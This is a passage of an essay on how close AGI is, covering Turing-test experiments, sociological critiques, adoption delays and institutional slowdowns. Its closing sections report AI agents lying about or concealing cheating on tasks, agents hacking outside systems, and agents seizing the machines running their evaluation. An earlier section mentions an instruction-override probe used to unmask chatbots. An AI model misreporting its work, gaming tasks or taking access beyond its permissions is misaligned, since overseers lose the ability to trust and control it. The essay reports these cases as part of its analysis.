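| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
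| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the real people in both groups, and Llama 3.1 roughly matched them. In previous three-party tests, interrogators had picked out older language models more than 90% of the time. If a model passed when interrogators were right no more than 70% of the time, both models would have passed without any persona, since interrogators identified the human in only 64% of games against GPT-4.5 and 62% against Llama. Even ELIZA would have come close with the Prolific group, who were right in 73% of its games.

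Other researchers have found similar results with different rules. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a study in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, and recognised the bots only 60% of the time. Their own game is harder because the machine has to imitate a particular person to people who know him. They built a system that drew on ten years of a researcher's private messages and tested it on 20 of his friends and colleagues. When the system competed against a friend who was also impersonating the researcher, the interrogators took the system for him in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the researcher himself, they chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. Guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as the first in about a third of such studies, and as the second in about a quarter, so these results are very weak evidence.

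### What a pass shows

A machine that passes the Turing test can replace a stranger in a short text conversation without the other person noticing. This is useful in customer service and fraud. But the test is a much better measure of this ability than of whether the machine could do a stranger's job.

The persona is the clearest reason for doubt. Telling GPT-4.5 to act like a teenager who didn't know much doubled its score, from 36% to 73%, but the weights were the same in both conditions, so the model had not become more intelligent. The test also doesn't measure general ability, because GPT-4o, which could write working programs, did no better on it than ELIZA, which could only rearrange sentences.

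Jones and Bergen agree that the Turing test measures how human a system seems, not how intelligent it is. But they deny that a model could win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the actual person in each game. Yet a machine with the right style can beat a real person if judges go by style, and these judges did. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned how a witness wrote.

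In the experiment, familiarity with chatbots did not reliably help the judges. The best tactics were to say something strange or to tell the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few judges tried them. When judges decided that a witness was human because it did not know something, they were often right. By 2025 a machine was more likely to give itself away by knowing too much than by knowing too little, the reverse of what would have been true in 1950.

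Many judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it was rude or sarcastic, and they did not expect an AI to be. That expectation was reasonable, but it was based on newer chatbots. Experts with hours to spare and money at stake might do much better, so these results do not show that any model would pass the two-hour adversarial test on Metaculus's list.

### Which claim would put AGI further off

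A lack of understanding would not delay AGI under most definitions, because they are based on what a system can do. Even Marcus defines it this way. In a bet he offered Elon Musk, he described AGI as flexible and general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's, and he says it need not be sentient. If AGI also required real understanding, it might take much longer, and we might never be able to tell whether it had been achieved.

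If models fail where familiar patterns no longer apply, AGI is further off. How much further depends on how far models can go beyond their training data. If they can't go far, developers need a new method, and nobody can say when they will find one. If they can go some way, developers can keep extending their range by collecting data on one kind of work after another. That would be slow and expensive, and developers would have to collect new data whenever a job changed.

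The Eliza effect can make people think AGI is closer than it is, though it does not make AGI harder to build. Forecasts based on how impressive a chatbot seems should therefore be later. Forecasts based on proofs and working code need little correction, because how convincing a proof sounds does not affect the result when a program checks it. The effect could also slow progress in work that no program can check, where developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters prefer a convincing answer to a correct one, training will make the models more convincing without making them better at the job.

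## The case that intelligence depends on society and on recognition

The Eliza effect depends on the people who judge a machine, but some critics think other people matter much more than that. They argue that minds become intelligent by growing up in a society, so a machine outside one can only borrow intelligence. Others argue that AGI will have arrived once enough people say it has. Researchers can test the first argument because it implies that machines will make particular mistakes. The second implies nothing about what machines can do, but it changes what announcements and forecasts of AGI mean.

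### Knowledge that belongs to groups

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) that knowledge belongs to groups and that brains mostly extract it from them. He compares a person to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid around it. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. He never served an apprenticeship in physics, but he twice passed as one of them in a version of Turing's game in which people impersonate members of a group.

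On his account, people enter a society in stages. In the family they learn to speak and pick up basic moral ideas. At school they learn to write, and some later learn a specialist language at university or at work. He speculates that the idea of truth also begins in the family, because parents call the same object by the same name every time. A child whose carers called a rattle a dog one day and a mother the next would never learn to name things.

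A language model learns from writing, as children do partway through school, but without first being raised in a family. It is also trained on all kinds of writers at once, including the cranks and propagandists that a family or a laboratory normally shields a beginner from. Collins thinks this explains why models make things up. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his, one of which, as far as he could tell, did not exist. A referee could not reproduce the error with a later version, but Collins replied that developers could fix one example without removing the cause.

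He had already applied this argument to AGI in his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*. In a passage quoted in Conversational Leadership's *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*, he says that no computer will have full human-like intelligence unless it is fully embedded in normal human society, and that incremental progress with current techniques will not embed one there. These claims are separate, since someone could agree that intelligence needs a society and still expect engineers to give machines a place in one fairly soon.

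### Six levels and a harder Turing test

Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, sorts the aims of AI into six levels.

| Level | Collins's name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| I | Engineered intelligence | Controls a washing machine or a power station |
| II | Asymmetrical prosthesis | Does a job a person once did, while people make up for its lapses |
| III | Symmetrical culture-consumer | Makes up for people's lapses as well as they make up for its own |
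| IV | Humanity-challenging culture-consumer | Does the same by broadly the same process as a person |
| V | Autonomous human-like society | Groups of machines develop cultures of their own |
| VI | Autonomous alien society | Groups of machines with a non-human kind of intelligence |

The important step is from Level II to Level III, and it depends on what Collins calls repair. When a friend mumbles, a listener uses the context to work out the missing words. People do the same for machines without noticing. If someone 69 inches tall uses a calculator to convert that height to centimetres, the result is 175.26. Height changes with each breath, so that figure is too exact, and the user reads it as 175. The calculator does the multiplication, but the user has to supply the knowledge of how people talk about height.

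A machine would show that it had reached Level III by passing a demanding Turing test, in which the judge uses broken speech and sentences that only make sense to someone who knows the social world. In one of his examples, the machine has to translate "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small" into French. The word for "it" must be feminine, because it refers to the suitcase (*la valise*). If the last word were "big", "it" would refer to the trophy (*le trophée*) and would have to be masculine. To choose correctly, a translator has to know that people put trophies in suitcases and not the reverse.

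In 2021 Collins placed AI at the top of Level II. Machines already solved about 90% of puzzles like the trophy one, but he expected them to fail on others, though he said he would be delighted to be proved wrong. Current chatbots easily handle that sentence and most misspelled or half-finished requests, so his old examples no longer distinguish people from machines. But Jones and Bergen's persona experiment does not show that models have reached Level III, because the judges had only five minutes and mostly made small talk. A demanding test would need judges who know how to look for lapses.

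### What physicists do not write down

Collins has since moved his argument from everyday conversation to frontier research. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) report that Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists called the work professionally done, but they decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations were incestuous, and something about the style seemed wrong. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements by talking to one another in small groups, and that language models are not part of these groups.

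Their other example is an early type of laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser, which kept one lead as short as it needed to be. People generally understood the reason and wrote it down only later. A model could have learned it by then, but scientists would have moved on to new devices with new unwritten tricks.

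This argument is persuasive about timing, since a model cannot read something before someone writes it down. It is less convincing as a claim that models can never acquire the missing knowledge, because plenty of published text reflects several of the physicists' reasons, such as the standing of a journal. Collins and Thorne reply that a statistical filter would also reject every radical new idea. But the physicists run that risk too, and one of them mentioned the danger of missing an unknown Einstein.

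Collins and Thorne also count emails and texts between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation. An AI company could let its models read its staff's messages, so access to much of this talk depends on permission as well as technology.

Collins and Thorne also concede, more importantly for forecasts, that machines can contribute at the frontier of what they call hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely on procedures that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology, and mathematics with machine-checked proofs seems to fit as well. If Patel is right that AI research mostly consists of testing recipes against a clear measure, it is also close to hypernormal, and their argument gives little reason to expect its automation to take long. But if AI research depends on judging which vague idea deserves a year's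 work, it looks more like the physicists' case.

Some philosophers deny that tacit knowledge has to be social. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on AI-generated science that presents both views, reports that Budding credits language models with tacit knowledge because their internal structure can meet a definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, though Davies himself denied this of neural networks. The two sides are partly talking about different things. A network can have know-how that nobody could write out, as AlphaGo did, and still lack knowledge of which papers a group of physicists would ignore.

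### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also offer an experiment based on the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant knows that one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to B. The contestant should accept, because the chance that the car is behind A is still 1/3, which leaves 2/3 for B.

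In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne suspect that this was because people had discussed the glass doors online or developers had inserted a correction, rather than because the models had become better at reasoning. To find out, they needed a puzzle nobody had discussed, so they asked what a contestant should do if the survivors of an apocalypse were playing the game.

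In April 2025, all 20 models tested recommended switching to B. All ten people whose answers were used considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol, but none of the models did. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, which has a 2/3 chance of hiding one, compared with 1/3 for B.

The comparison between people and models was not quite even. Collins and Thorne set aside four of the 14 people's replies, two of them because they gave no reasons. Those two people may have missed the point, as the models did. The models' answer is also defensible, since the question said that the survivors had agreed to play the Monty Hall game, in which the car is the prize. But even if all four rejected replies counted as failures, 10 of 14 people noticed something that none of the 20 models did.

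It is less clear what this implies about AGI. Collins and Thorne expected models to solve the puzzle within a year or two, because by then people would have written about it. On their theory, models fail at first because they don't understand, and succeed later only because the answer is in their training data. A better test would use new puzzles for each generation of models. If models only learn what people have already worked out, each generation should fail new puzzles about as often as the last. A steadily falling failure rate would mean that they are learning something more general.

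One result in the paper already suggests this. Collins kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way in, and ChatGPT handled the puzzle perfectly. Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". They accept that better designs and training improve models, but deny that every sudden improvement is a gain in reasoning.

### Whether a chatbot is already partly socialised

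An obvious reply to Collins is that language models seem to get at least a partial upbringing in society. They train on an enormous record of what people have said to one another, and then people rate and correct the models' answers.

Collins accepts much of this. He says deep learning and language models have succeeded because they come closer to socialisation than any earlier AI. But he calls the correction by human raters "retrospective socialisation". Developers act as surrogate parents, adding a moral code by hand after the system has already been trained on a vast range of text. He cites a report that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to a firm in Kenya, whose workers labelled the toxic ones. A child learns in the opposite order, hearing from a few trusted people first and from cranks later.

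To show that consciousness is not the issue, Collins imagines a human baby that can somehow read and whose only upbringing is access to the internet. The baby would have experiences, but in his view it would form no stable picture of the world. He concludes that socialisation works better when it is more restricted. Developers have partly done this, though for other reasons, by filtering their training text more carefully. The resulting gains fit Collins's diagnosis but suggest that engineers can address the problem without raising a machine in a family.

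Collins's reply is stronger on correction by users. A new employee usually changes a little after a colleague corrects them, but Collins pointed out that ChatGPT kept no memory of an exchange once it had ended. Later systems can save notes, and developers can use people's ratings in the next round of training. These systems still lack continual learning, and solving that engineering problem would answer much of his complaint.

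Collins leaves open the possibility that machines could acquire a society. In 2024 he suggested raising one in a family, as researchers once did with apes such as Washoe, and thought that computers were more promising pupils than apes. Two years later, Collins and Thorne imagined placing a model in a group of physicists to learn from their talk. They warned that adding speech in general would be dangerous, because nobody could control so much new material without the boundaries that groups of experts maintain. His argument has therefore become a technical one about how machines learn, though he still thinks that what they lack is social.

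### Models as tools like print and markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models should be compared to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies (quoted in Pixel Envy's *‘Large A.I. Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies’*). They reject the idea that a model is like a pupil, and think it is a mistake to ask how close large models are to becoming intelligent agents.

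Shalizi (2025), one of the four co-authors, explains cultural technologies by noting that ideas cannot pass directly from one mind to another, so people put them into an outside form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. Writing and sound recording changed that process, and he thinks language models change it again. He sees them more as a new form of information retrieval than as minds. *AI as Social Technology*, a follow-up to the 2025 article, calls it a "category error" to believe that language models are self-motivated agents in the making.

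Comparing a model to a social technology is a good way to describe where its knowledge comes from, but is much less informative about what it can do. A market is also a social technology, and it can produce a price that reflects facts scattered among thousands of traders, none of whom knows them all. A model could likewise combine people's knowledge into something new, rather than only repeat what they have said.

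The library analogy also fits some uses better than others. Someone who asks a chatbot for the causes of the First World War uses it rather like a library. An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error and tries again does something no library does, even if it learned every step from people. Whether such an agent is "self-motivated" is a separate question, because an employer can give a month of work to a system with no aims of its own.

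### Intelligence as a property of groups

James Evans, another of the four, has since drawn a much more optimistic lesson from the idea that intelligence is social. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of groups rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so in this sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

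Evans and colleagues think something similar happens inside a single reasoning model. In the reasoning that these models write out before answering, the researchers found what they call a "society of thought", in which different voices argue, question and check one another. Nobody trained the models to do this, but the behaviour increased when developers rewarded them only for correct answers. The researchers say that this behaviour explains the models' advantage on hard problems, and that they confirmed this by amplifying the conversation.

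They conclude that developers should build societies of agents instead of a single giant mind. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Rules and roles would keep the copies in order, much as a court works because everyone knows what the judge and jury do, whoever they are. People would remain members of these groups.

Collins and Evans agree that intelligence is collective but disagree about whether machines can form the collective. The voices in a reasoning model can correct each other's mistakes, but they all come from one network, and none has knowledge that the network lacks. A group of physicists is useful partly because its members trained in different places and have made different mistakes with equipment. Copies of one agent start with the same knowledge and can differ later only through their tools, notes and tasks.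 Agents that kept learning from separate jobs would be much closer to a human group.

The proposal by Evans and colleagues also resembles Level V on Collins's scale. Collins thinks machines would need human-like bodies to develop and sustain a human-like culture, since a society of talking dogs would not keep a word for "tennis racket" for long. Agents that only prove theorems or write software may not need much of that culture. Collins also thinks it is probably sensible not to build Level V machines at all, in case their culture is violent.

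The group view makes "human-level" harder to define. A skilled professional relies on colleagues, reference books and institutions, so comparing one model with one isolated person leaves out much of what makes people competent. It might be fairer to compare a thousand agents with a firm of a thousand people. By that standard, the agents could reach human level even if each had serious gaps, provided the others could make up for them.

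### Turing's forecast about opinion

Besides his forecast about machines, Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) contrasts these two changes. People may start to use a word more loosely, as when they say that a slow computer is thinking, without believing anything new about computers. They may also change their minds about what machines do.

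People often speak loosely of machines thinking, but educated opinion has not settled on whether they do. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) identifies three camps: those who think language models have passed Turing's test and show signs of intelligence, those who think they have passed without being intelligent, and those who think they have not passed. Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people could say that machines think without expecting to be contradicted, but a quarter of a century after that date, they can still expect an argument.

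Many AI researchers complain that people stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Collins remembers that mental arithmetic was a sign of great ability when he was at school, until pocket calculators made it ordinary. He agrees that something has gone wrong if critics keep changing the standard, but he blames the enthusiasts, who he thinks should be the first to say what a new system still cannot do. He says enthusiasts also change the standard when they try to impress an audience with tricks instead of facing the hardest tests.

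Some of this movement is reasonable. People once took chess as a sign of general intelligence because the humans who were good at it were usually good at other things. Chess programs showed that the skill could exist without those other abilities, so it stopped being useful evidence of general intelligence. It would be less reasonable to dismiss a task that people valued for its own sake, such as finding a new proof or writing a working program, because the result is worth just as much when a machine produces it.

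Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have argued since 2023 that AI already deserves to be called generally intelligent, and a comment in *Nature* made a similar case in 2026. Because Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of skill, the claim can be true even though models have no lasting memory and robots are clumsy. For the same reason, an employer or a forecaster can learn little from it about which jobs machines can do.

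### The contract that depended on AGI

Declaring AGI had financial consequences under Microsoft's original investment deal with OpenAI. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*, OpenAI could trigger the deal's AGI clause by itself. The companies changed this in October 2025, when Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration.

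Several terms of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI depended on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service until AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that revenue sharing would continue until the panel verified AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

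The arrangement lasted about six months. The programmer Simon Willison, who has collected the versions of the clause, quotes a February 2026 joint statement that left the definition and the process unchanged. But on 27 April the companies amended the deal again. OpenAI now makes capped payments to Microsoft through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis of the new terms, concludes that the AGI condition on payments is gone.

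The panel's verdict could have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, but it would not have made any model more capable. Similarly, a jury can make a defendant legally guilty but cannot change what happened. The contract also gave each company an interest in the answer, which is a good reason to distrust a declaration from either.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a little over four months after that amendment. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at a briefing that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* quotes his prediction that in a couple of years people will date AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model.

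Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman presented his claim about AGI as a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. If AGI is whatever users later agree to call AGI, no test today could prove Brockman wrong.

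Other parts of the announcement were easier to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores for mathematics, unfamiliar games and other work. Forlini (2026) reported the next day, in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, that the company had already changed several of them. An outside group can rerun a test to check whether a score is correct, while people can argue for years about whether the AGI era has begun.

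Forecasts that look purely technical can also depend on recognition. To answer the Forecasting Research Institute's question about when most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, for example, a forecaster has to predict the panel's judgment as well as the technology. The panellists might agree years after AGI arrives if they wait for proof in every occupation, or too early if they rely on impressive demonstrations.

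### What remains factual without the label

The claim that AGI is only a matter of agreement is right about where the threshold lies, but a model's abilities don't depend on what people call it. If everyone stopped using the term AGI tomorrow, researchers could still find out whether a given model could run a company's accounts for a year without a serious error, how much that would cost, and whether the model did the job better in December than in January. They could also find out whether each new generation of models fails fewer fresh puzzles than the last, and whether a model that listened to physicists for a year would ignore the same papers they do.

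For a few kinds of work, though, recognition is part of the job. A court ruling is binding because a legal system appointed the judge, so a machine that wrote better rulings would still not be a judge. Patients may follow advice from a doctor they trust and ignore the same advice from a machine. If AGI is defined as outperforming professionals in every desk occupation, a machine may need some of this recognition to qualify.

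## The case that institutions, not technology, set the pace

Laws and licensing boards can keep a capable machine out of a job, firms take years to reorganise, voters object to data centres, and AI companies sometimes decide to slow down. Some of these obstacles delay the use of existing AI, and others delay the building of better AI. Delays in use postpone AGI itself only if its definition requires it to be on sale or at work in the economy.

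### AI as Normal Technology

The best-known argument about the use of AI comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They think AI may change as much as the industrial revolution did, but they call it "normal" because they expect it to affect society the way earlier technologies did, in stages that move at different speeds. Narayanan (2026) described these stages in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July.

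| Stage | Electricity | AI in software |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Physicists discover the principles | Companies train better models |
| Products | Engineers design appliances | Companies turn models into coding agents |
| Early adoption | Factory owners swap steam for electric power | Programmers try agents and learn how to use them well |
| Adaptation | Owners redesign the whole factory | Perhaps firms write their own software instead of buying it |

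Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, covers the last two stages. Narayanan thinks models are improving rapidly but adaptation takes decades. He says adaptation has not really begun even among programmers, who adopted AI earlier than most.

He guesses that if agents could write ten-million-line programs without bugs or security holes, it would make little sense for billions of people to share one program when each team could have its own. In Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), he added that a software engineer's main job might then be to find out what a client needs. Even with a better model, firms would have to change what they buy and sell, and whom they hire, for this to happen.

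Narayanan also doubts that AI can become far better than people at most work. In chess, people are limited by how much they can calculate, so a computer can beat them easily. In writing, people disagree about what is good, and a writer often needs knowledge that comes only from dealing with the world. He thinks there is also a limit to how persuasive any text can be. In their debate, Kokotajlo replied that an AI only slightly better than the best people at everything would still be a superintelligence, and that it could work much faster than they do. Narayanan's argument here is about the limits of the technology, and a reader can reject it and still accept the four stages.

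### Forty years of factory electrification

Before electricity, one large steam engine drove the machines in a factory through gears and belts. Factory owners at first replaced only the engine with an electric power source, but Narayanan says this did not work. The benefits came when owners realised they could send electric power wherever they needed it, and so arrange the building around an assembly line. By his account, this took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers. The economic historian Paul David used the same history in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

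Narayanan concludes that an AI agent will not be a "drop-in replacement" for a worker, any more than an electric motor was for a steam engine. Someone has to redesign the work first, and an AI company cannot do that for its customers.

The economist Noah Smith emphasises how quickly a technology can spread once it is profitable. On his blog Noahpinion, he cites Fiszbein and colleagues (2024) on electrification and Bartel (2005) on computer-controlled machines. He says they found that productivity rises very quickly but briefly where a technology has become useful enough to adopt.

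Both accounts can be right. Suppose converting a factory takes only a year, but each year only one owner in 40 finds it worthwhile. The whole industry will take 40 years to convert, although no owner spends more than a year on it. A long national average is therefore weak evidence of how fast a firm can move once it has a reason to.

Many firms may have reason to reorganise around AI at about the same time. A firm can start using a new model over the internet on the day of its release, without waiting for a power line or for an old engine to wear out. Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI could also help plan the reorganisation. These differences make 40 years look too long for office work. They matter less in medicine or law, where someone has to decide who is liable for a machine's mistakes.

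### Reliability and the cost of checking

Adoption is also slow because a model that can do a task may still fail at it too often. Companies sell agents as workers that can write code or clear a backlog of files overnight. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* that agents keep behaving in ways their developers did not expect, and that some appear to lie about their work.

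Suppose an agent instantly does a job that takes an employee an hour. If checking the result takes 40 minutes, and the employee has to redo one job in five, the average cost in human time is

40 + (0.2 × 60) = 52 minutes

The firm saves eight minutes, so it may reasonably decide that the agent isn't worth using. If checking took five minutes, the time required would fall to 17 minutes. An agent that misreports what it did makes checking slower, because the employee can't trust its summary.

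The rest of the job can also limit the gain. If writing code takes 40 of the 100 days needed to release a program, and agents make that part five times as fast, the release takes 68 days. Even if the code took no time, the release would take 60 days, because people have to agree on what to build, test it and persuade customers to install it. A large rise in the amount of code can therefore produce a much smaller rise in finished software.

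Adoption figures therefore need careful reading. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. A firm that says yes may have given a whole department's work to agents, or may have one employee who uses a chatbot to tidy up letters. The answers are good evidence of early adoption but much weaker evidence of adaptation.

Delays caused by the technology are also easy to blame on institutions. The delay is social if a firm avoids agents because its managers dislike change, but mostly technical if checking the agents' work costs nearly as much as doing it, in which case a more reliable model would remove the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework covers both kinds of delay, so slow adoption can support it without showing that institutions are the cause.

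### The AI company as its own first customer

The main objection to arguing from slow adoption about AGI is that an AI company can use its models before anyone else does. In the Bankless debate, Narayanan said the world of 2027 would look more or less like that of 2025, and Kokotajlo said he expected this too. In *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo had published two months earlier, AI improves very rapidly inside the companies in 2027 while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Slow adoption elsewhere in 2026 is therefore not evidence against his scenario.

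An AI company also avoids most of the obstacles to adoption. It needs no licence to let an agent run an experiment on its own computers, its staff know the tools well, and it has strong reasons to reorganise around them. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say their models have contributed to their own development. According to Noahpinion, METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but its 80% guess relies on data that outsiders cannot see.

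Narayanan accepts that this could be an exception to his framework. He says the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. But he is not very worried about it, because he thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That may be true, but it concerns AGI's effects, not its arrival.

Kokotajlo thinks even adoption would be fast once superintelligence existed. He told Narayanan that bottlenecks would remain, but that fully automating the economy might take something like a year instead of 20. He based this partly on the Second World War, when American factories switched from making cars to making planes. He expects fear of China to make the US government cut regulations in a similar way. He also expects superintelligent AI to carry out the change three to five times faster than people did,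 reasoning that the best human organisations, such as SpaceX, are already much faster than ordinary ones, such as Boeing.

The war shows that institutions can move quickly when a government and most of its citizens want them to. It is weaker evidence that they can do so when many citizens oppose the change. The factories also had a buyer for every plane, and their workers kept their jobs. A government that wanted to automate the economy in a year would have to deal with millions of people who were about to lose their jobs.

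AI companies also depend partly on their customers, whose payments help buy chips. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if METR had found that the pace of AI progress had doubled. If firms find agents too troublesome to use, AI companies will eventually have less money for research. Investors can cover the shortfall for some years, which delays and weakens the effect of slow adoption on research.

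### Pauses, power and politics

Institutions can also restrain AI development directly. In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu describes the reaction after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside systems. Some of the companies' safety researchers resigned or called the race irresponsible. The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, then joined calls to "pace" the frontier, meaning to advance more slowly and with better safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its training during 2026 and shelved a planned release.

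These measures did not delay new models for long. At the end of November, Zvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra that month. A week later, he reported in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei had written a second essay on pacing the frontier, with five proposals for legislation and some steps Anthropic was taking alone. OpenAI had agreed to allow some form of embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work within the company. Inspectors may notice a dangerous model sooner, but they slow development only if the company has to act on what they find.

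OpenAI also suggested that companies publish the perplexity of their base models, which have had only pre-training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Regulators could use it to track how fast pre-training is improving, and perhaps to limit the rate. But it would not capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could obey a limit on perplexity and still make its models much better at mathematics or programming.

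If all the leading companies stopped for six months and then resumed at the old rate, every milestone would come six months later. If they instead continued at half speed, the remaining time would double. Smith argues that even this slower pace would achieve little. Halving the rate of progress would move an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He considers this a small gain if the explosion would be a catastrophe, but it is a large change for a forecaster, since many disagreements about when AGI will arrive are over a few years.

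Smith doubts that anyone could arrange a complete halt. He quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the military and economic advantages of automation were so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. In Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Ruxandra Teslo says that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own. If one company stops alone, it loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and AGI may arrive almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

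An international agreement could slow AI development. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose that the US and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). That date is part of their recommendation, not a forecast. They expect superintelligence within a few years but think governments could delay it by more than a decade.

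Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms now because he thinks stopping will be harder later. In Patel's summary of his reasoning, until the companies can protect their models and research secrets, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A company that saw its models going wrong might then be afraid to slow down, because a rival could continue with the stolen copy. On this argument, institutions have the most influence over the date of AGI before AI research speeds up, when the danger is least obvious.

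Limited electricity and chips slow both the development and the use of AI, because the same data centres train new models and run existing ones. A company short of power has to divide it between research and customers. If it favours research, its models may improve while prices rise and customers wait. Shortages are a serious problem for forecasts that assume computing power will keep growing rapidly, but less serious for those that expect large gains from better software on a fixed number of chips.

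Public opposition could also slow either the development or the use of AI, depending on its target. A ban on AI therapists would delay use but hardly affect training. A town that refused permission for a data centre would delay development, unless the developer found another town. Narayanan told an audience of researchers that the political backlash would grow stronger if they accepted that AI would do much of their work and set no clear boundaries. If opponents only kept AI out of workplaces, AI companies could still use it for research.

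### Erdil on misbehaving AI

Ege Erdil already thinks runaway software progress is unlikely in the next few years, and in his discussion with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast he raised a further obstacle to it. He thinks misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, will slow recursive self-improvement. If an AI company cannot trust its automated researchers, it will have to slow its own research, even if no government asks it to.

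Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* already provides some evidence of the problem. It describes agents that cheat on a task and then don't mention it when they continue work on the same project. A later agent may read a misleading write-up of the cheating and believe it. The apparent quality of these systems' output improves faster than its actual quality, especially when the output is hard to check. People working with them often think they are making progress, then find out that the work went much less well than they thought.

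A little cheating could do a lot of damage in research, because results build on each other. If 5% of an agent's results are false, and a conclusion depends on ten of them, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The company has to check the work or risk spending months of computing time on a mistake. It also has to stop agents from attacking other systems. According to Christiano's lectures, in the incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers that ran their evaluation.

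Erdil's obstacle matters most if the misbehaviour is frequent and visible. Yair Halberstadt, a writer on the forum LessWrong, calls it naive to expect misaligned models to force companies to slow down (*Why I support prosaic alignment*, 2026). With so much money at stake, he expects companies to hide such misbehaviour with superficial fixes that seem to work but fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations. These fixes might let a company release its next model on time, but research would still slow down if the agents kept faking experiments. It might not slow down if the agents did excellent research while concealing some other aim.

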